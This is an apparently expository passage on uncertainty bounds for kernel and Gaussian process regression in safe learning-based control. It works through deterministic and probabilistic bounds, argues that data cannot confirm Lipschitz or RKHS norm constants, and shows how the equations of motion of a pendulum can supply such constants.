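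Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, limit the total energy of the noise instead, so that the squares of all n errors sum to at most E². They merge this with the norm bound into one condition: ‖f‖² plus the noise energy divided by λ is at most B² + E²/λ, for some number λ > 0. Every plant that satisfies the original conditions satisfies the merged one. Under it, the extreme values of f(x) have a closed form, μ(x) ± βσ(x), with

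β² = B² + E²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Here y is the list of measurements, I is the identity matrix, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process whose noise variance is set to λ. The formula comes from Gaussian processes, but nothing in the argument is random. Any λ gives a valid bound, and they prove that the best λ for each x gives the exact answer to the original problem. In the running example with c = 0.01 and B = 1, the energy is at most 10 × 0.01² = 0.001, and λ = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.25 at x = 0.5.

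*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several noise limits at once, each with its own λ, and to plants with several outputs. The paper shows that every stationary point of the function to be minimised is a global minimum, so ordinary gradient descent is enough, and that stopping it early still gives a valid bound. Its example is the unmodelled acceleration of a simulated quadrotor in wind that blows harder sideways than vertically. On the paper's measure of looseness, where 0 is the tightest possible bound, bounds that treat the two noise components separately averaged 0.22 with 100 measurements, even with an exact method. An older closed-form bound averaged 0.70. Using the joint limit was slow with a general convex solver, which took 0.7 seconds on average with 100 measurements and about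 five minutes with 1,000.

Deterministic bounds of this kind allow any noise within ±c, including a constant error such as a sensor always reading 0.01 too high, so averaging repeated measurements doesn't help by itself. If we measure f several times at one state, its value there must lie between the highest reading minus c and the lowest reading plus c. That interval is narrow only if the readings are spread widely. As Scharnhorst and colleagues point out, two readings that differ by exactly 2c determine the value exactly.

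### High-probability bounds

If the noise has mean zero and doesn't depend on past noise, averaging does help, and a bound can take advantage of it. The high-probability bound from the first section, |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), then holds with

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

As before, B bounds the plant's norm, K is the kernel matrix of the samples, and λ is the noise variance used to compute μ and σ, which need not equal the true variance. The actual noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Mean-zero noise whose magnitude never exceeds c satisfies this with R = c. The determinant grows as samples are added, and it grows most for samples whose values the earlier ones do not already predict.

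The formula comes from splitting the error μ(x) − f(x) into a smoothing part, which would remain if the measurements were exact, and a noise part. The smoothing part is at most Bσ(x), by an argument like the one for the power function. The noise part is at most σ(x)·√(Q/λ), where Q = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε and ε is the list of measurement errors. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation R at fixed samples, the expected value of exp(Q/2R²) is exactly √det(I + K/λ). By Markov's inequality, exp(Q/2R²) is then at most √det(I + K/λ)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms shows that Q is at most R²(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) with the same probability, which gives β.

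This calculation also settles a discrepancy in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), which has 2 ln det in one line and ln det in the next. The square root of the determinant in the expected value cancels the factor of 2, so ln det is correct. The line with 2 ln det is still a valid but looser bound.

In the running example, let λ = 0.01, R = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and B = 1. The log-determinant is 31.5 and 2 ln(1/δ) is 9.2, so β = 1 + 0.1 × √40.7 = 1.64. At x = 0.5, σ is 0.234 and the bound is 0.38, compared with 0.23 for the deterministic bound with c = 0.01. If the noise is ten times larger (R = 0.1), β is 7.4 and the bound is 1.7, which is useless because a function of norm 1 never exceeds 1 with this kernel.

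The probabilistic bound can be tighter than the deterministic one when there are many measurements at one state. After a thousand measurements at a single state with R = 0.1, β is 5.6 but σ is only 0.003, so the probabilistic bound there is 0.018. The deterministic bound could still be as large as 0.1 if all the readings were the same.

### From Srinivas to the 2026 bounds

Srinivas and colleagues introduced bounds of the form βσ(x) in 2010, for bounded noise. Their β depends on the maximum information gain, which measures how much the most informative possible set of n samples could reveal about the function. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) extended the result to sub-Gaussian noise, with smaller constants:

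β = B + R·√(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where Γ is the maximum information gain. It is hard to compute, and because it refers to the best possible samples instead of the actual ones, it makes the bound larger than necessary. Koller and colleagues use a similar formula.

In 2021 Fiedler and two co-authors replaced Γ with the log-determinant of the actual kernel matrix, which we can compute directly. The formula above is older and slightly better. Fiedler and colleagues explain that it follows from results in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis, which machine-learning researchers have seldom used. The thesis covers samples chosen based on earlier measurements, and the bound holds for all sample sizes at once. The two formulas are identical for λ below 1, and Fiedler and colleagues expect a negligible difference otherwise.

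All these formulas multiply the whole noise term by σ(x), which is large wherever there are few data. But the noise hardly affects the estimate far from the data, because the mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements and the weights there are close to zero. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, therefore bound the two sources of error separately. In their bound, B multiplies a corrected standard deviation that leaves out the noise, and the noise term is proportional to the Euclidean norm of the weight vector. They prove the noise bound on a finite grid of states, then use the continuity of the kernel to extend it to the states between grid points.

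For the running example with R = 0.01, this gives a bound of about 0.26 at x = 0.5, of which 0.22 comes from B and about 0.04 from the noise. The older formula gave 0.38. Better treatment of the noise can't reduce the bound much further, because most of it now comes from B.

In simulations with B = 5 and up to 1,000 samples in one to three dimensions, the new bound enclosed a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every case. Another bound from the 2021 paper was up to 7.5% tighter with few samples, but its noise factor grows with the square root of the number of samples, and it soon became looser.

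Teutsch and colleagues also treat noise with heavier tails. In the hardest case, we know only the variance of the noise, and the multiplier on the noise term grows with the square root of the number of grid points instead of its logarithm. In the running example with 5,000 grid points, the multiplier rises from 5.4 to 1,000, and the bound is far above 1 again. They acknowledge that this limits the bound's use and suggest using a bound that holds at one state at a time or, if a limit on the size of f is known, truncating large measurements.

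### A plant drawn at random

*Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) replaces the norm bound B with the assumptions that the plant is a random draw from the Gaussian process with kernel k and that the measurement noise is Gaussian. Given the data, f(x) at any one state x is then Gaussian with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), so it lies within 2.6σ(x) of μ(x) with probability 99%.

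To get a guarantee at every state, Lederer and colleagues put a grid with spacing τ over the domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the plant lies within √(2 ln(M/δ))·σ(x) of the mean at all M grid points. Between grid points, they rely on a Lipschitz constant for the plant. This constant matters much less than in the previous section's proofs because it multiplies τ instead of the distance to the nearest sample. The grid is used only in the proof, so τ can be as small as we like, and the multiplier on σ(x) grows only with the logarithm of M.

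For the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), with ten samples on the interval from 0 to 1, noise variance 0.01, τ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 7.1 and the correction for states between grid points is below 0.01. The Lipschitz constant can also be derived from the kernel, because assuming that the function is a random draw implies a distribution for its slope. The formula gives a constant of about 63 that holds with probability 99%, although the slope of a random draw at any given state has a standard deviation of only 1.4. This loose constant has a negligible effect on the bound because it is multiplied by 10⁻⁹. The theorem does not cover the exponential kernel, whose random draws are too jagged to have a Lipschitz constant.

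The follow-up paper *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) bounds σ(x) by counting the samples near x. If the kernel equals 1 at distance zero and decreases with distance, then m samples within distance ρ of x and noise variance v give σ(x)² ≤ 1 − k(ρ)²/(1 + v/m), where k(ρ) is the kernel's value at distance ρ. For example, σ(x) is at most 0.14 with the exponential kernel, v = 0.01 and a hundred samples within 0.01 of x. If the number of samples within ρ of x keeps growing as ρ shrinks to zero, σ(x) goes to zero.

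### Why random draws fall outside the RKHS

The norm premise and the random-draw premise use the same kernel, but for the usual kernels no typical plant satisfies both. Let f be a random draw, and let y be the list of its exact values at n different states. The smallest-norm function through these values, s, has squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y, where K is the kernel matrix for those states. Since y is Gaussian with covariance matrix K, this squared norm is a sum of n squared independent standard Gaussian variables, so its mean is n. With 1,000 samples, the squared norm of s is about 1,000 and its norm is about 32. The norm of f is at least the norm of s for every n, and the norm of s grows without limit as n increases, so f has no finite norm, with probability one.

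Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, note that the mean μ used as the estimate belongs to the RKHS even though draws from the Gaussian process do not. The mean is a weighted sum of finitely many kernel functions, so its RKHS norm is finite. With the exponential kernel, the mean is differentiable everywhere except at the samples, whereas a draw is as jagged as a Brownian motion path.

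Lederer and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to prefer the random-draw premise. They argue that the RKHS is small compared with the support of the Gaussian process, and that it shrinks as the kernel gets smoother. For exp(−(x − y)²), they contrast an RKHS of analytic functions with a support that includes all continuous functions. This comparison favours their premise less than it seems to, because the support consists of the functions that draws can approximate arbitrarily well, and functions in this RKHS can also approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well. The draws are infinitely differentiable with probability one, so a plant with a slack cable violates both premises for this kernel.

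Their complaint about constants is stronger, because B and the information gain are very hard to calculate. In 2019, Lederer and colleagues reported that control engineers typically used heuristic values instead.

### What each premise promises about one plant

These proofs assume that the plant is a fixed function with RKHS norm at most B, so the probability 1 − δ is only over the measurement noise. The guarantee holds for every such plant, and the deterministic bounds hold in every experiment whose noise stays within the assumed limits.

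When the plant is assumed to be a random draw from a Gaussian process, the probability is over both the plant and the noise. If we drew many plants and measured each one, the bound would contain at least a fraction 1 − δ of them, but for a particular plant it may fail every time we repeat the measurements.

Suppose the residual in the running example is e(x) = 2cos(10πx), which is zero at all ten samples. With the exponential kernel, a random draw that is zero at the samples has a standard deviation of 0.31 at x = 0, so it lies between −0.93 and 0.93 there with probability 99.7%. The true value, e(0) = 2, is outside this interval. Repeating the measurements gives the same ten zeros and therefore the same interval. The 99.7% is still correct for the population of draws. The norm premise with B = 1 also fails, since this residual has a norm of 31.5. With B = 32 the premise holds, and the bound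 of 9.9 at x = 0 is correct but too wide to be of much use.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, consider a random target function unsuitable for many applications in learning-based control because there is only one unknown system. The random-draw premise applies more literally to a manufacturer whose robots vary from unit to unit, if the variation follows the chosen Gaussian process. For a single machine, the 99% expresses a degree of belief about its dynamics, held before the measurements and updated by the data. This probability over functions is easy to confuse with a probability over the data. Scampicchio and colleagues, for instance, use a β derived from the norm premise but write the bound as a probability over the updated Gaussian process. Fiedler and colleagues specify that the probability refers to the random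 data and that f is fixed.

Assuming that the function is a random draw does not remove the need for a constant either. Multiplying the kernel by 100 makes the draws ten times larger and, without noise, also makes σ(x) ten times larger, so the kernel's height plays much of the role of B. Lederer and colleagues (2021) recognise that the prior has to fit what an engineer knows about the plant, and they choose the kernel's parameters by maximising the likelihood of the data, with known limits on the plant's derivatives as constraints.

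## Proofs that data cannot confirm the constant

Every bound so far requires someone to supply a constant, L or B. Measurements show how much the plant varies from one sample to the next, so finitely many of them can show that a proposed constant is too small, but not that it is large enough. This can be proved by constructing a second plant that matches every measurement but needs a larger constant.

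### Two plants with the same measurements

Suppose that in the running example the plant equals the learned model g, so the residual is zero everywhere. We build a second plant by adding a triangular bump to g. The bump is zero up to x = 0.45, rises linearly to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 0.55. Both plants produce the same ten measurements, because the bump is zero at every sample.

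The assumption L = 2 holds for the plant without the bump, and so does the resulting bound of 0.10. For the plant with the bump, the error at x = 0.5 is five times the bound, because the sides of the bump have a slope of 10. Any procedure that uses only the measurements returns the same constant for both plants. A constant below 10 is too small for the plant with the bump, and for any constant of 10 or more, a taller bump in the same gap would have steeper sides. The argument also holds for smooth plants, because an infinitely differentiable bump fits in the same gap. A new sample at x = 0.5 would reveal this bump, but it would leave two gaps of width 0.05, and a bump of the same height fits in either of them with a slope of 20.

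The construction works in an RKHS too. By the definition of the power function P, the smallest-norm function that is zero at all samples and equals A at c has norm A/P(c). This function is orthogonal to the interpolant s, so adding it to s gives a plant with squared norm ‖s‖² + A²/P(c)². With the exponential kernel exp(−|x − y|) and measurements of 0.30 at x = 0.45 and 0.40 at x = 0.55, ‖s‖² is 0.18 and P(0.5) is 0.22. A bump of height 0.5 at x = 0.5 then needs a norm of about 2.24, and the plant with the bump has norm 2.28. This plant fits both measurements exactly, so they do not rule out a plant that violates the assumption B = 1.

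A smoother kernel raises the norm a function needs to fit the data and still deviate between samples. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), a function that is zero at all ten samples and 0.5 at x = 0.5 needs a norm above 140. Such a function still exists and fits the data exactly, although it can't be flat outside one gap between samples because it is analytic.

The largest A for which ‖s‖² + A²/P(c)² is at most B² is P(c)√(B² − ‖s‖²), which is the error bound from the previous section. Similarly, Lr is the height of the tallest bump of slope L that fits in the widest gap. A worst-case bound is therefore the height of the tallest hidden bump that the regularity assumption permits, and assuming a value of L or B means assuming that no taller one exists.

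Scharnhorst and colleagues state that, for any finite set of samples and any proposed bound at an unsampled state, some function in the RKHS fits the data and exceeds the bound by as much as we like. They add that assuming Lipschitz continuity without limiting the constant is vacuous. Some Lipschitz function fits any finite set of exact measurements, so no such set can refute the assumption. Such data also cannot refute the assumption that the plant belongs to the RKHS of one of these kernels. Data can contradict these assumptions only when they set a number, such as L = 2 or B = 1. Wenzel and colleagues consider a plant outside the RKHS easy to detect, because the norms of its interpolants grow without limit as we add samples. But a plant in the RKHS with a large norm could also produce growing norms over a finite number of samples, so the growth suggests that the plant is outside the RKHS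 but doesn't prove it.

### Random samples

Random sampling does not close the gaps. If we draw 100 states uniformly from the interval, the chance that all of them miss a bump of width 0.01 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance is also about 37% for any larger number of draws n if the bump has width 1/n. With six state variables, a bump that spans a tenth of the range of each one fills a millionth of the domain, so a million draws all miss it about 37% of the time.

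A Bayesian analysis leads to the same conclusion. If a bump of width 0.01 has a prior probability of 50%, its probability is still 27% after 100 random draws miss it. If the samples lie on a fixed grid and the bump lies between grid points, the measurements are equally probable with and without it, so its probability stays at 50%.

### What measurements can refute

If two exact measurements differ by 0.3 at states 0.1 apart, L is at least 3, so it cannot be 2. The steepest slope between any two samples is a lower limit on L, and the norm of the interpolant is a lower limit on the plant's norm. Adding samples never lowers either limit. For the plant with the bump, the ten samples give zero for both limits. An eleventh sample at x = 0.52, on the side of the bump, raises the slope limit to 10 and the norm limit to 1.46.

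Noise makes a value of B harder to rule out. In the previous section, exact values of 0.30 and −0.30 at x = 0.45 and 0.55 ruled out B = 1. If each reading can be off by 0.1, the true values could be 0.20 and −0.20. A function of norm 0.92 fits those values, so the data no longer rule out B = 1. A conflict with noisy data therefore shows that at least one of B and the noise limit c is too small, but not which one. Scharnhorst and colleagues point out that new samples can invalidate a noise limit estimated from old ones, and the user then has to enlarge it.

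They also suggest computing the lower limit on the norm and enlarging it to get an upper bound. The error bound then depends heavily on the enlargement factor. With exact readings of 0.30 and −0.30, setting B equal to the lower limit makes the term √(B² − ‖s‖²) zero, so the bound is zero at every state. At x = 0.5, the bound is 0.14 if B is 10% above the limit and 0.53 if B is twice the limit. The measurements provide no basis for choosing the factor. When the residual is zero at every sample, the lower limit is also zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero.

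Control engineers have a formal version of refutation called model invalidation. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) builds upper and lower envelopes from old noisy data and a Lipschitz constant, then checks whether any system between the envelopes could have produced a newly recorded path. If none could, the path comes from a different system or the constant is too small. A path that passes the check supports no conclusion, and the paper states that its condition does not work for validation.

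Their simulation shows that passing the test is weak evidence. The old data came from three vehicles that steered towards their common centre, and the 20 new paths came from vehicles that steered away from it. With the smallest data sets, the test rejected the wrong model on none of the 20 paths. It rejected the model on more paths as the old data grew from 16 points to 208.

When the constant is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from the steepest observed slope, corrected for noise. They subtract twice the output noise from the difference in outputs and add twice the state noise to the distance. With a difference of 0.30, a distance of 0.1, output noise of 0.01 and state noise of 0.005, this gives 0.28/0.11 = 2.5. (For the result to be a lower limit on L, the numerator also has to allow for the random disturbances in their model, which their formula leaves out.)

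They then cite a result from learning theory to argue that, with enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability. This does not follow, because the theorem only limits how often a random pair of states violates the estimate. With 461 random pairs, it guarantees with 99% confidence that this happens less than 1% of the time. For the residual with the spike 0.002 wide, the true constant is 1,000, but an estimate of zero satisfies the theorem because it fails only for pairs with at least one state in the spike, which are 0.4% of all pairs.

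### A confidence bound from below

With random noise, the lower limit on L becomes a lower confidence bound. Despite its title, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) gives a lower bound. Keslin notes that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every input, because L is the steepest slope over the whole domain.

Keslin assumes several normally distributed measurements at each sampled state. For any candidate function, we take its distance from the average measurement at each state, divide by the standard error of that average, and add up the results. For the true function, this total has a known distribution, so we can compute a cutoff that it exceeds with probability α. The estimate is the smallest constant for which some function has a total below the cutoff. With probability at least 1 − α, the true function's total is below the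 cutoff, so the estimate is no larger than the true constant.

Suppose the averages at two states 0.1 apart are 0 and 0.30, each with a known standard error of 0.05. For α = 0.05 the cutoff is 3.16, so the gap between the true values can be at most 3.16 × 0.05 = 0.16 smaller than the gap between the averages. The true values therefore differ by at least 0.14, and the lower bound on L is 0.14 / 0.1 = 1.4. The data refute L = 1 at 95% confidence, but not L = 2.

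Keslin proves that the estimate converges to the true constant as the number of randomly chosen states goes to infinity. The proof does not give the number of samples needed to get close, and a narrow enough bump can make that number arbitrarily large. Keslin also suggests that with a large α the estimate will often exceed the true constant, so it can in some sense serve as an upper bound. As α approaches 1, the cutoff falls to zero and the estimate rises to the steepest slope between the averages, which is 3 in the example. Any overestimate therefore comes from noise in the averages. For the plant with the hidden bump, the averages are all close to zero, and repeating the measurements at the same ten states pushes the estimate towards zero instead of 10.

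*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives a general explanation for this one-sidedness, worked out for probability distributions. From a random sample we may be able to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a distribution has at least three peaks, but never that it has at most three. Donoho takes all distributions compatible with the sample at the chosen confidence level and reports the smallest number of peaks among them. This gives only a lower limit because a tiny change to a distribution can add a peak but can't remove a pronounced one.

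Lipschitz constants behave in the same way, and Keslin's bound is the same procedure with functions in place of distributions. A ripple of height 0.001 and wavelength 0.00001 hardly changes a function's values, but it adds a slope of over 600. If a function rises by 0.3 over a distance of 0.1, however, any function within 0.01 of it everywhere still has a slope of at least 2.8 somewhere. Noise alone therefore prevents data from giving an upper limit on L, even without gaps between samples. The ripple makes L = 2 false but is harmless because it moves the plant by only 0.001, whereas a tall bump between samples is dangerous.

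### Intervals that adapt to the data

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved that one cannot avoid choosing a constant by letting the data determine the width of the interval, making it narrow where the plant looks smooth and wide where it looks rough. His proof is for estimating a probability density from random draws, and he notes that the same analysis covers functions measured with noise.

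The proof is short, especially for the running example, which has no noise. Suppose we want an interval for the residual at x = 0.5 that contains the true value with probability at least 95% for every residual with slope at most L. Consider triangular bumps with height t at x = 0.5, for every t between −0.05L and 0.05L. Each has an allowed slope and gives the same ten zeros as data, so the procedure returns the same interval for all of them (or draws it from the same distribution). This interval must contain each t with probability at least 95%. Its average length is the integral, over all t, of the probability that it contains t, so the average length is at least 0.95 × 0.1L, which is 0.19 for L = 2 and 0.95 for L = 10.

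This holds even if the true residual is zero everywhere. An interval that is valid for plants with slopes up to 10 must be wide enough for a slope of 10 on every plant, including flat ones.

With noise, a flat plant and a bumpy plant no longer produce identical data, but their data are still hard to tell apart. By Low's inequality, if the probability of any event differs by at most 0.1 between the two plants, a 95% confidence interval for the value at x must have an average length of at least 0.90 times the difference between the plants' values there. With n measurements and a first derivative of at most M, the best possible length is proportional to M^(1/3)n^(−1/3). Choosing the length from the data can shorten the interval by at most a constant factor, even when the true derivative is well below M.

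Low notes that some estimators adapt to unknown smoothness, so their average error is close to the best possible for smooth and rough functions alike. Yet it may be impossible to say anything from the data about how accurate such an estimator has been. A neural network can therefore be an excellent model of a plant even though its user cannot prove it from the same measurements.

Later work refined the result without overturning it. Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, give sharp lower bounds on the expected length of such intervals. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) stresses that intervals of optimal length need smoothness parameters that are unknown in most applications. It helps somewhat to measure error over the whole function, for example by root mean square, instead of at a point.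 Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, construct valid sets whose size, measured this way, does adapt, but they call even this adaptation "necessarily limited in scope".

### Premises that restore an upper limit

Data can give an upper limit on the slope if we add another premise, such as a limit M on the second derivative. The slope at any point between two samples then differs from the average slope between them by at most Mh/2, where h is the spacing. In the running example, with average slopes of zero and M = 20, the residual's slope is at most 1 between the samples. But data cannot confirm M any more than it can confirm L, because a smooth bump of height 0.5 with a large second derivative can go undetected between samples, just as the triangle can.

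Wenzel and colleagues assume that the plant f is somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS requires. They prove that the norm of f − s, where s is the interpolant, then shrinks at least as fast as a power of the covering radius, and they use this to extrapolate the norm of f from the norms of successive interpolants. The theorem does not give the constant in front of the power, which depends on f. With the exponential kernel, adding an infinitely differentiable bump to f between two samples preserves the smoothness assumption but changes none of the interpolants, so the extrapolated norm stays the same. A known limit on the plant's norm in the smoother space would turn the estimate into a bound, but that limit would also have to be justified.

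Convexity requires no constant. The slope of a convex function never decreases. Between the second and the second-to-last sample, it is therefore at least the average slope between the first two samples and at most the average slope between the last two. For ten exact measurements of x² in the running example, those averages are 0.2 and 1.8, so convexity and the data guarantee that the slope is at most 1.8 between 0.15 and 0.85. The true maximum there is 1.7.

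If the plant is increasing, its value at any state lies between the measured values on either side. With 0.30 at x = 0.45 and 0.40 at x = 0.55, f(0.5) is between 0.30 and 0.40. A slope limit of 2 gave the same interval earlier, but this argument needs no limit on the slope. Monotonicity has to be assumed for the plant, not the residual, because subtracting an increasing model from an increasing plant can give a function that goes up and down. For noisy data, Low reports that Hengartner and Stark constructed intervals for increasing functions in 1995 that do adapt to an unknown degree of roughness, within a certain range.

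Two samples in the wrong order refute the assumption that a plant is increasing, but samples cannot confirm it, because the function may have a bump between them. In *On Nonparametric Tests of Positivity/Monotonicity/Convexity*, Juditsky and Nemirovski (2002) analyse tests for whether a function is increasing or convex. They find that measuring how far a function is from either shape is essentially as hard as estimating the function itself. Their error bounds also assume that the function belongs to a Hölder class, so a test meant to justify replacing a smoothness limit with a shape assumption still relies on a smoothness limit.

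In 2010, Giné and Nickl proposed a subtler premise called self-similarity, which requires a function to be about as rough at fine scales as it looks at coarse ones. Suppose we smooth the function by averaging it over a window of width h. For every small h, the smoothed and original functions must differ somewhere by at least εBhᵞ, where γ is the degree of smoothness, B is the limit on roughness (not an RKHS norm here) and ε is a positive constant. We can then estimate the function's roughness from the data, and confidence bands can adapt to it while remaining valid.

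However, the user still has to choose ε. Armstrong (2018) proves in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* that the width of any such band must grow in proportion to ε^(−1/(2γ+1)), and that no band can adapt to ε. For γ = 1, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 as a precaution makes the band 4.6 times as wide, and more data do not remove this factor. The self-similarity condition also covers windows far narrower than the data can resolve, so no finite experiment can confirm it. It excludes linear plants for every ε, because averaging a straight line over a symmetric window returns the same line.

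### Whether every inference has this problem

A natural objection is that this problem is not specific to Lipschitz constants, since all reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones relies on a premise that the observations do not establish, and science proceeds anyway. For example, Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, recall Bahadur and Savage's proof that no finite-length confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution. Suppose a quantity equals a million with probability one in 10,000 and is otherwise zero. Its mean is 100, but a hundred draws are all zero 99% of the time, missing the rare value just as samples can miss the bump.

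The objection is right that no bound comes from data alone, so the lack of proof is not by itself a reason to reject a constant. But some premises are easier to defend than others. To estimate how often a model's error exceeds some tolerance, an engineer needs only independent random test states. A frequency always lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 draws are enough to estimate it to within 0.043 with 95% confidence, whatever the plant is like. The engineer can design the experiment so that the draws are random, but cannot make the plant's slope small that way.

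Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020), in *Functions with average smoothness*, get further with this kind of premise by replacing the Lipschitz constant, which a single pair of points can make arbitrarily large, with an average of the slopes at different points. With more data, a learner can be more confident that its fitted function is smooth on average, and the resulting bounds on prediction error assume nothing about the true function. However, they bound only the average error, and the residual with the spike has an average slope of only about 14 by their definition.

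A worst-case bound therefore needs an assumption about the plant, but with more data a weaker assumption is enough. With ten samples, an error of 0.5 can go undetected between them if the residual's slope reaches 10. With 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the slope would have to reach 1,000. If an engineer can justify only L ≤ 50, the ten samples give a useless bound of 2.5 and the thousand give a bound of 0.025. With six state variables, each halving of the bound takes 64 times as many samples, so more data are a much poorer substitute for a good constant.

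## What physical knowledge of the plant can supply

If data cannot confirm a Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope of the dynamics, an engineer has to justify it from knowledge of the machine. For mechanical systems, a short derivation from the equations of motion often gives one. Fiedler and colleagues name physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulation as possible sources, though they leave it to practitioners to judge each case. A norm bound is much harder to get from such knowledge.

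### A slope limit from the equations of motion

The state of a frictionless pendulum, a weight on a light rod of length l, is its angle θ from upright and its angular velocity ω. Its equations of motion are θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = (9.81/l) sin θ. The Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of the right-hand sides) has rows (0, 1) and ((9.81/l) cos θ, 0). Its norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, is the larger of 1 and (9.81/l)|cos θ|. If we know only that the rod is at least 0.9 m long, the norm is at most 9.81/0.9 = 10.9 in SI units at every state, so the vector field has Lipschitz constant K = 10.9.

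The same number bounds the one-step map. If the pendulum starts from two nearby states, the gap between the two paths grows at a rate of at most 10.9 times its size, so after 0.05 s it has grown by a factor of at most e^0.545 ≈ 1.72. A slightly longer calculation gives a tighter bound. The squared gap, Δθ² + Δω², grows at a rate of at most 2(1 + 10.9)|Δθ||Δω|, which is at most 11.9 times the squared gap. The gap itself therefore grows at a rate of at most 5.95 times its size, and the factor falls to e^0.2975 ≈ 1.35. Near the upright position the true factor is 1.34 for the shortest allowed rod, so this bound can hardly be tightened.

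These numbers depend on the units, because the state mixes an angle with a speed. If we measure speed in multiples of 3.3 rad/s, which is √10.9, the vector field's Lipschitz constant drops from 10.9 to 3.3. The plant is the same, but distances between states have changed, so the covering radius must be measured in the new units too.

Deriving a Lipschitz constant from the physics requires a range for each parameter. Koller and colleagues simulate a pendulum with a 0.5 m rod, a mass of 0.15 kg, friction proportional to speed and a motor. Gravity alone gives a slope of 19.6. One newton-metre of motor torque changes the angular acceleration by 26.7 rad/s², so with torque as a third coordinate the constant is 33.2. The mass cancels out of the gravity term but not the torque term, so if it could be as low as 0.10 kg, the constant would be 44.7.

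Many systems also need a bounded domain to have a finite Lipschitz constant. The pendulum does not, since the slope of a sine never exceeds 1, but the equations of the cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole) in the same paper contain the term θ̇² sin θ. Its slope in θ̇ can reach 2|θ̇|, so a finite constant requires a limit on the pole's angular speed, and doubling that limit doubles the maximum slope. For the one-step map, the limit has to hold throughout the step, not just at its start.

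Most of the risk is that the equations have the wrong form. Suppose the 0.5 m pendulum has a rubber stop that pushes back with 50 N·m per radian. On contact, the stop adds a slope of 50/0.0375 ≈ 1,300, about forty times the constant derived without it. Scampicchio and colleagues mention other gaps in the standard model of a robot arm, such as contact with its surroundings, inaccurate moments of inertia, and changes over time from mechanical stress. A high-fidelity simulator helps only as far as it includes such effects, and finitely many runs give only a lower limit on its constant, just as measurements do.

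Mechanics gives a bound K on the slope of the plant, but the tightest proofs use the slope of the residual, which is the difference between the plant and the learned model. If the model is a neural network with slope bound γ, we can only bound the residual's slope by K + γ. Suppose instead that the model is the pendulum equation with an assumed rod length of 1 m, and the true length l is between 0.9 and 1.1 m. The residual is then 9.81(1/l − 1) sin θ, and its slope is at most 1.09, compared with K + γ = 10.9 + 9.81 = 20.7. If the model leaves out viscous friction, the friction adds to the residual's slope. This added slope is 2.67 for the pendulum of Koller and colleagues.

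### From a slope limit to a norm bound

For the kernel exp(−|x − y|) on an interval from a to b, the RKHS norm is an ordinary integral:

‖e‖² = ½(e(a)² + e(b)²) + ½∫(e² + e′²) dx.

*Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) gives it in the equivalent form e(a)² + ½∫(e + e′)² dx. We can verify the formula by checking that the inner product of e with k(·, x) is e(x). To the left of x, the kernel's slope equals its height, so the integrand ek + e′k′ is the derivative of ek. To the right, the slope is minus the height, so the integrand is minus that derivative. With the factor of ½, the integral is therefore e(x) minus half the value of ek at each end, and the boundary terms add those halves back.

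For x² on [−1, 1], the three parts of the squared norm are 1, 0.2 and 1.333. The norm is √2.533 ≈ 1.5916, which matches the exact value Wenzel and colleagues list.

In the running example, the residual e is zero at ten samples and has slope at most 2, so |e| ≤ 0.1. The boundary terms contribute at most 0.01 to B², the integral of e² at most 0.005 and the integral of e′² at most 2, so B = √2.015 ≈ 1.42. Midway between samples P is 0.22 and the kernel bound is 0.32, compared with 0.10 from the slope limit alone.

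Converting the slope limit into a norm bound loses a factor of three because the norm bound limits the total of e′² over the interval but not how it is distributed. A triangular bump of height 0.32 in a single gap, with sides of slope 6.3 and zero everywhere else, has nearly the same norm as a function with slope 2 throughout. The norm bound has to allow for this bump, although the original slope limit rules it out. The loss grows with the number of samples. With a thousand samples, the kernel bound is 0.032 and the slope bound is 0.001.

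We can avoid the loss by applying the formula to one gap at a time. On the interval from 0.45 to 0.55, the residual is zero at both ends, B is at most 0.45, and the bound is again 0.45 × 0.22 = 0.10. In this example, the kernel doesn't improve on the bound from the slope limit, even when we use it as carefully as possible.

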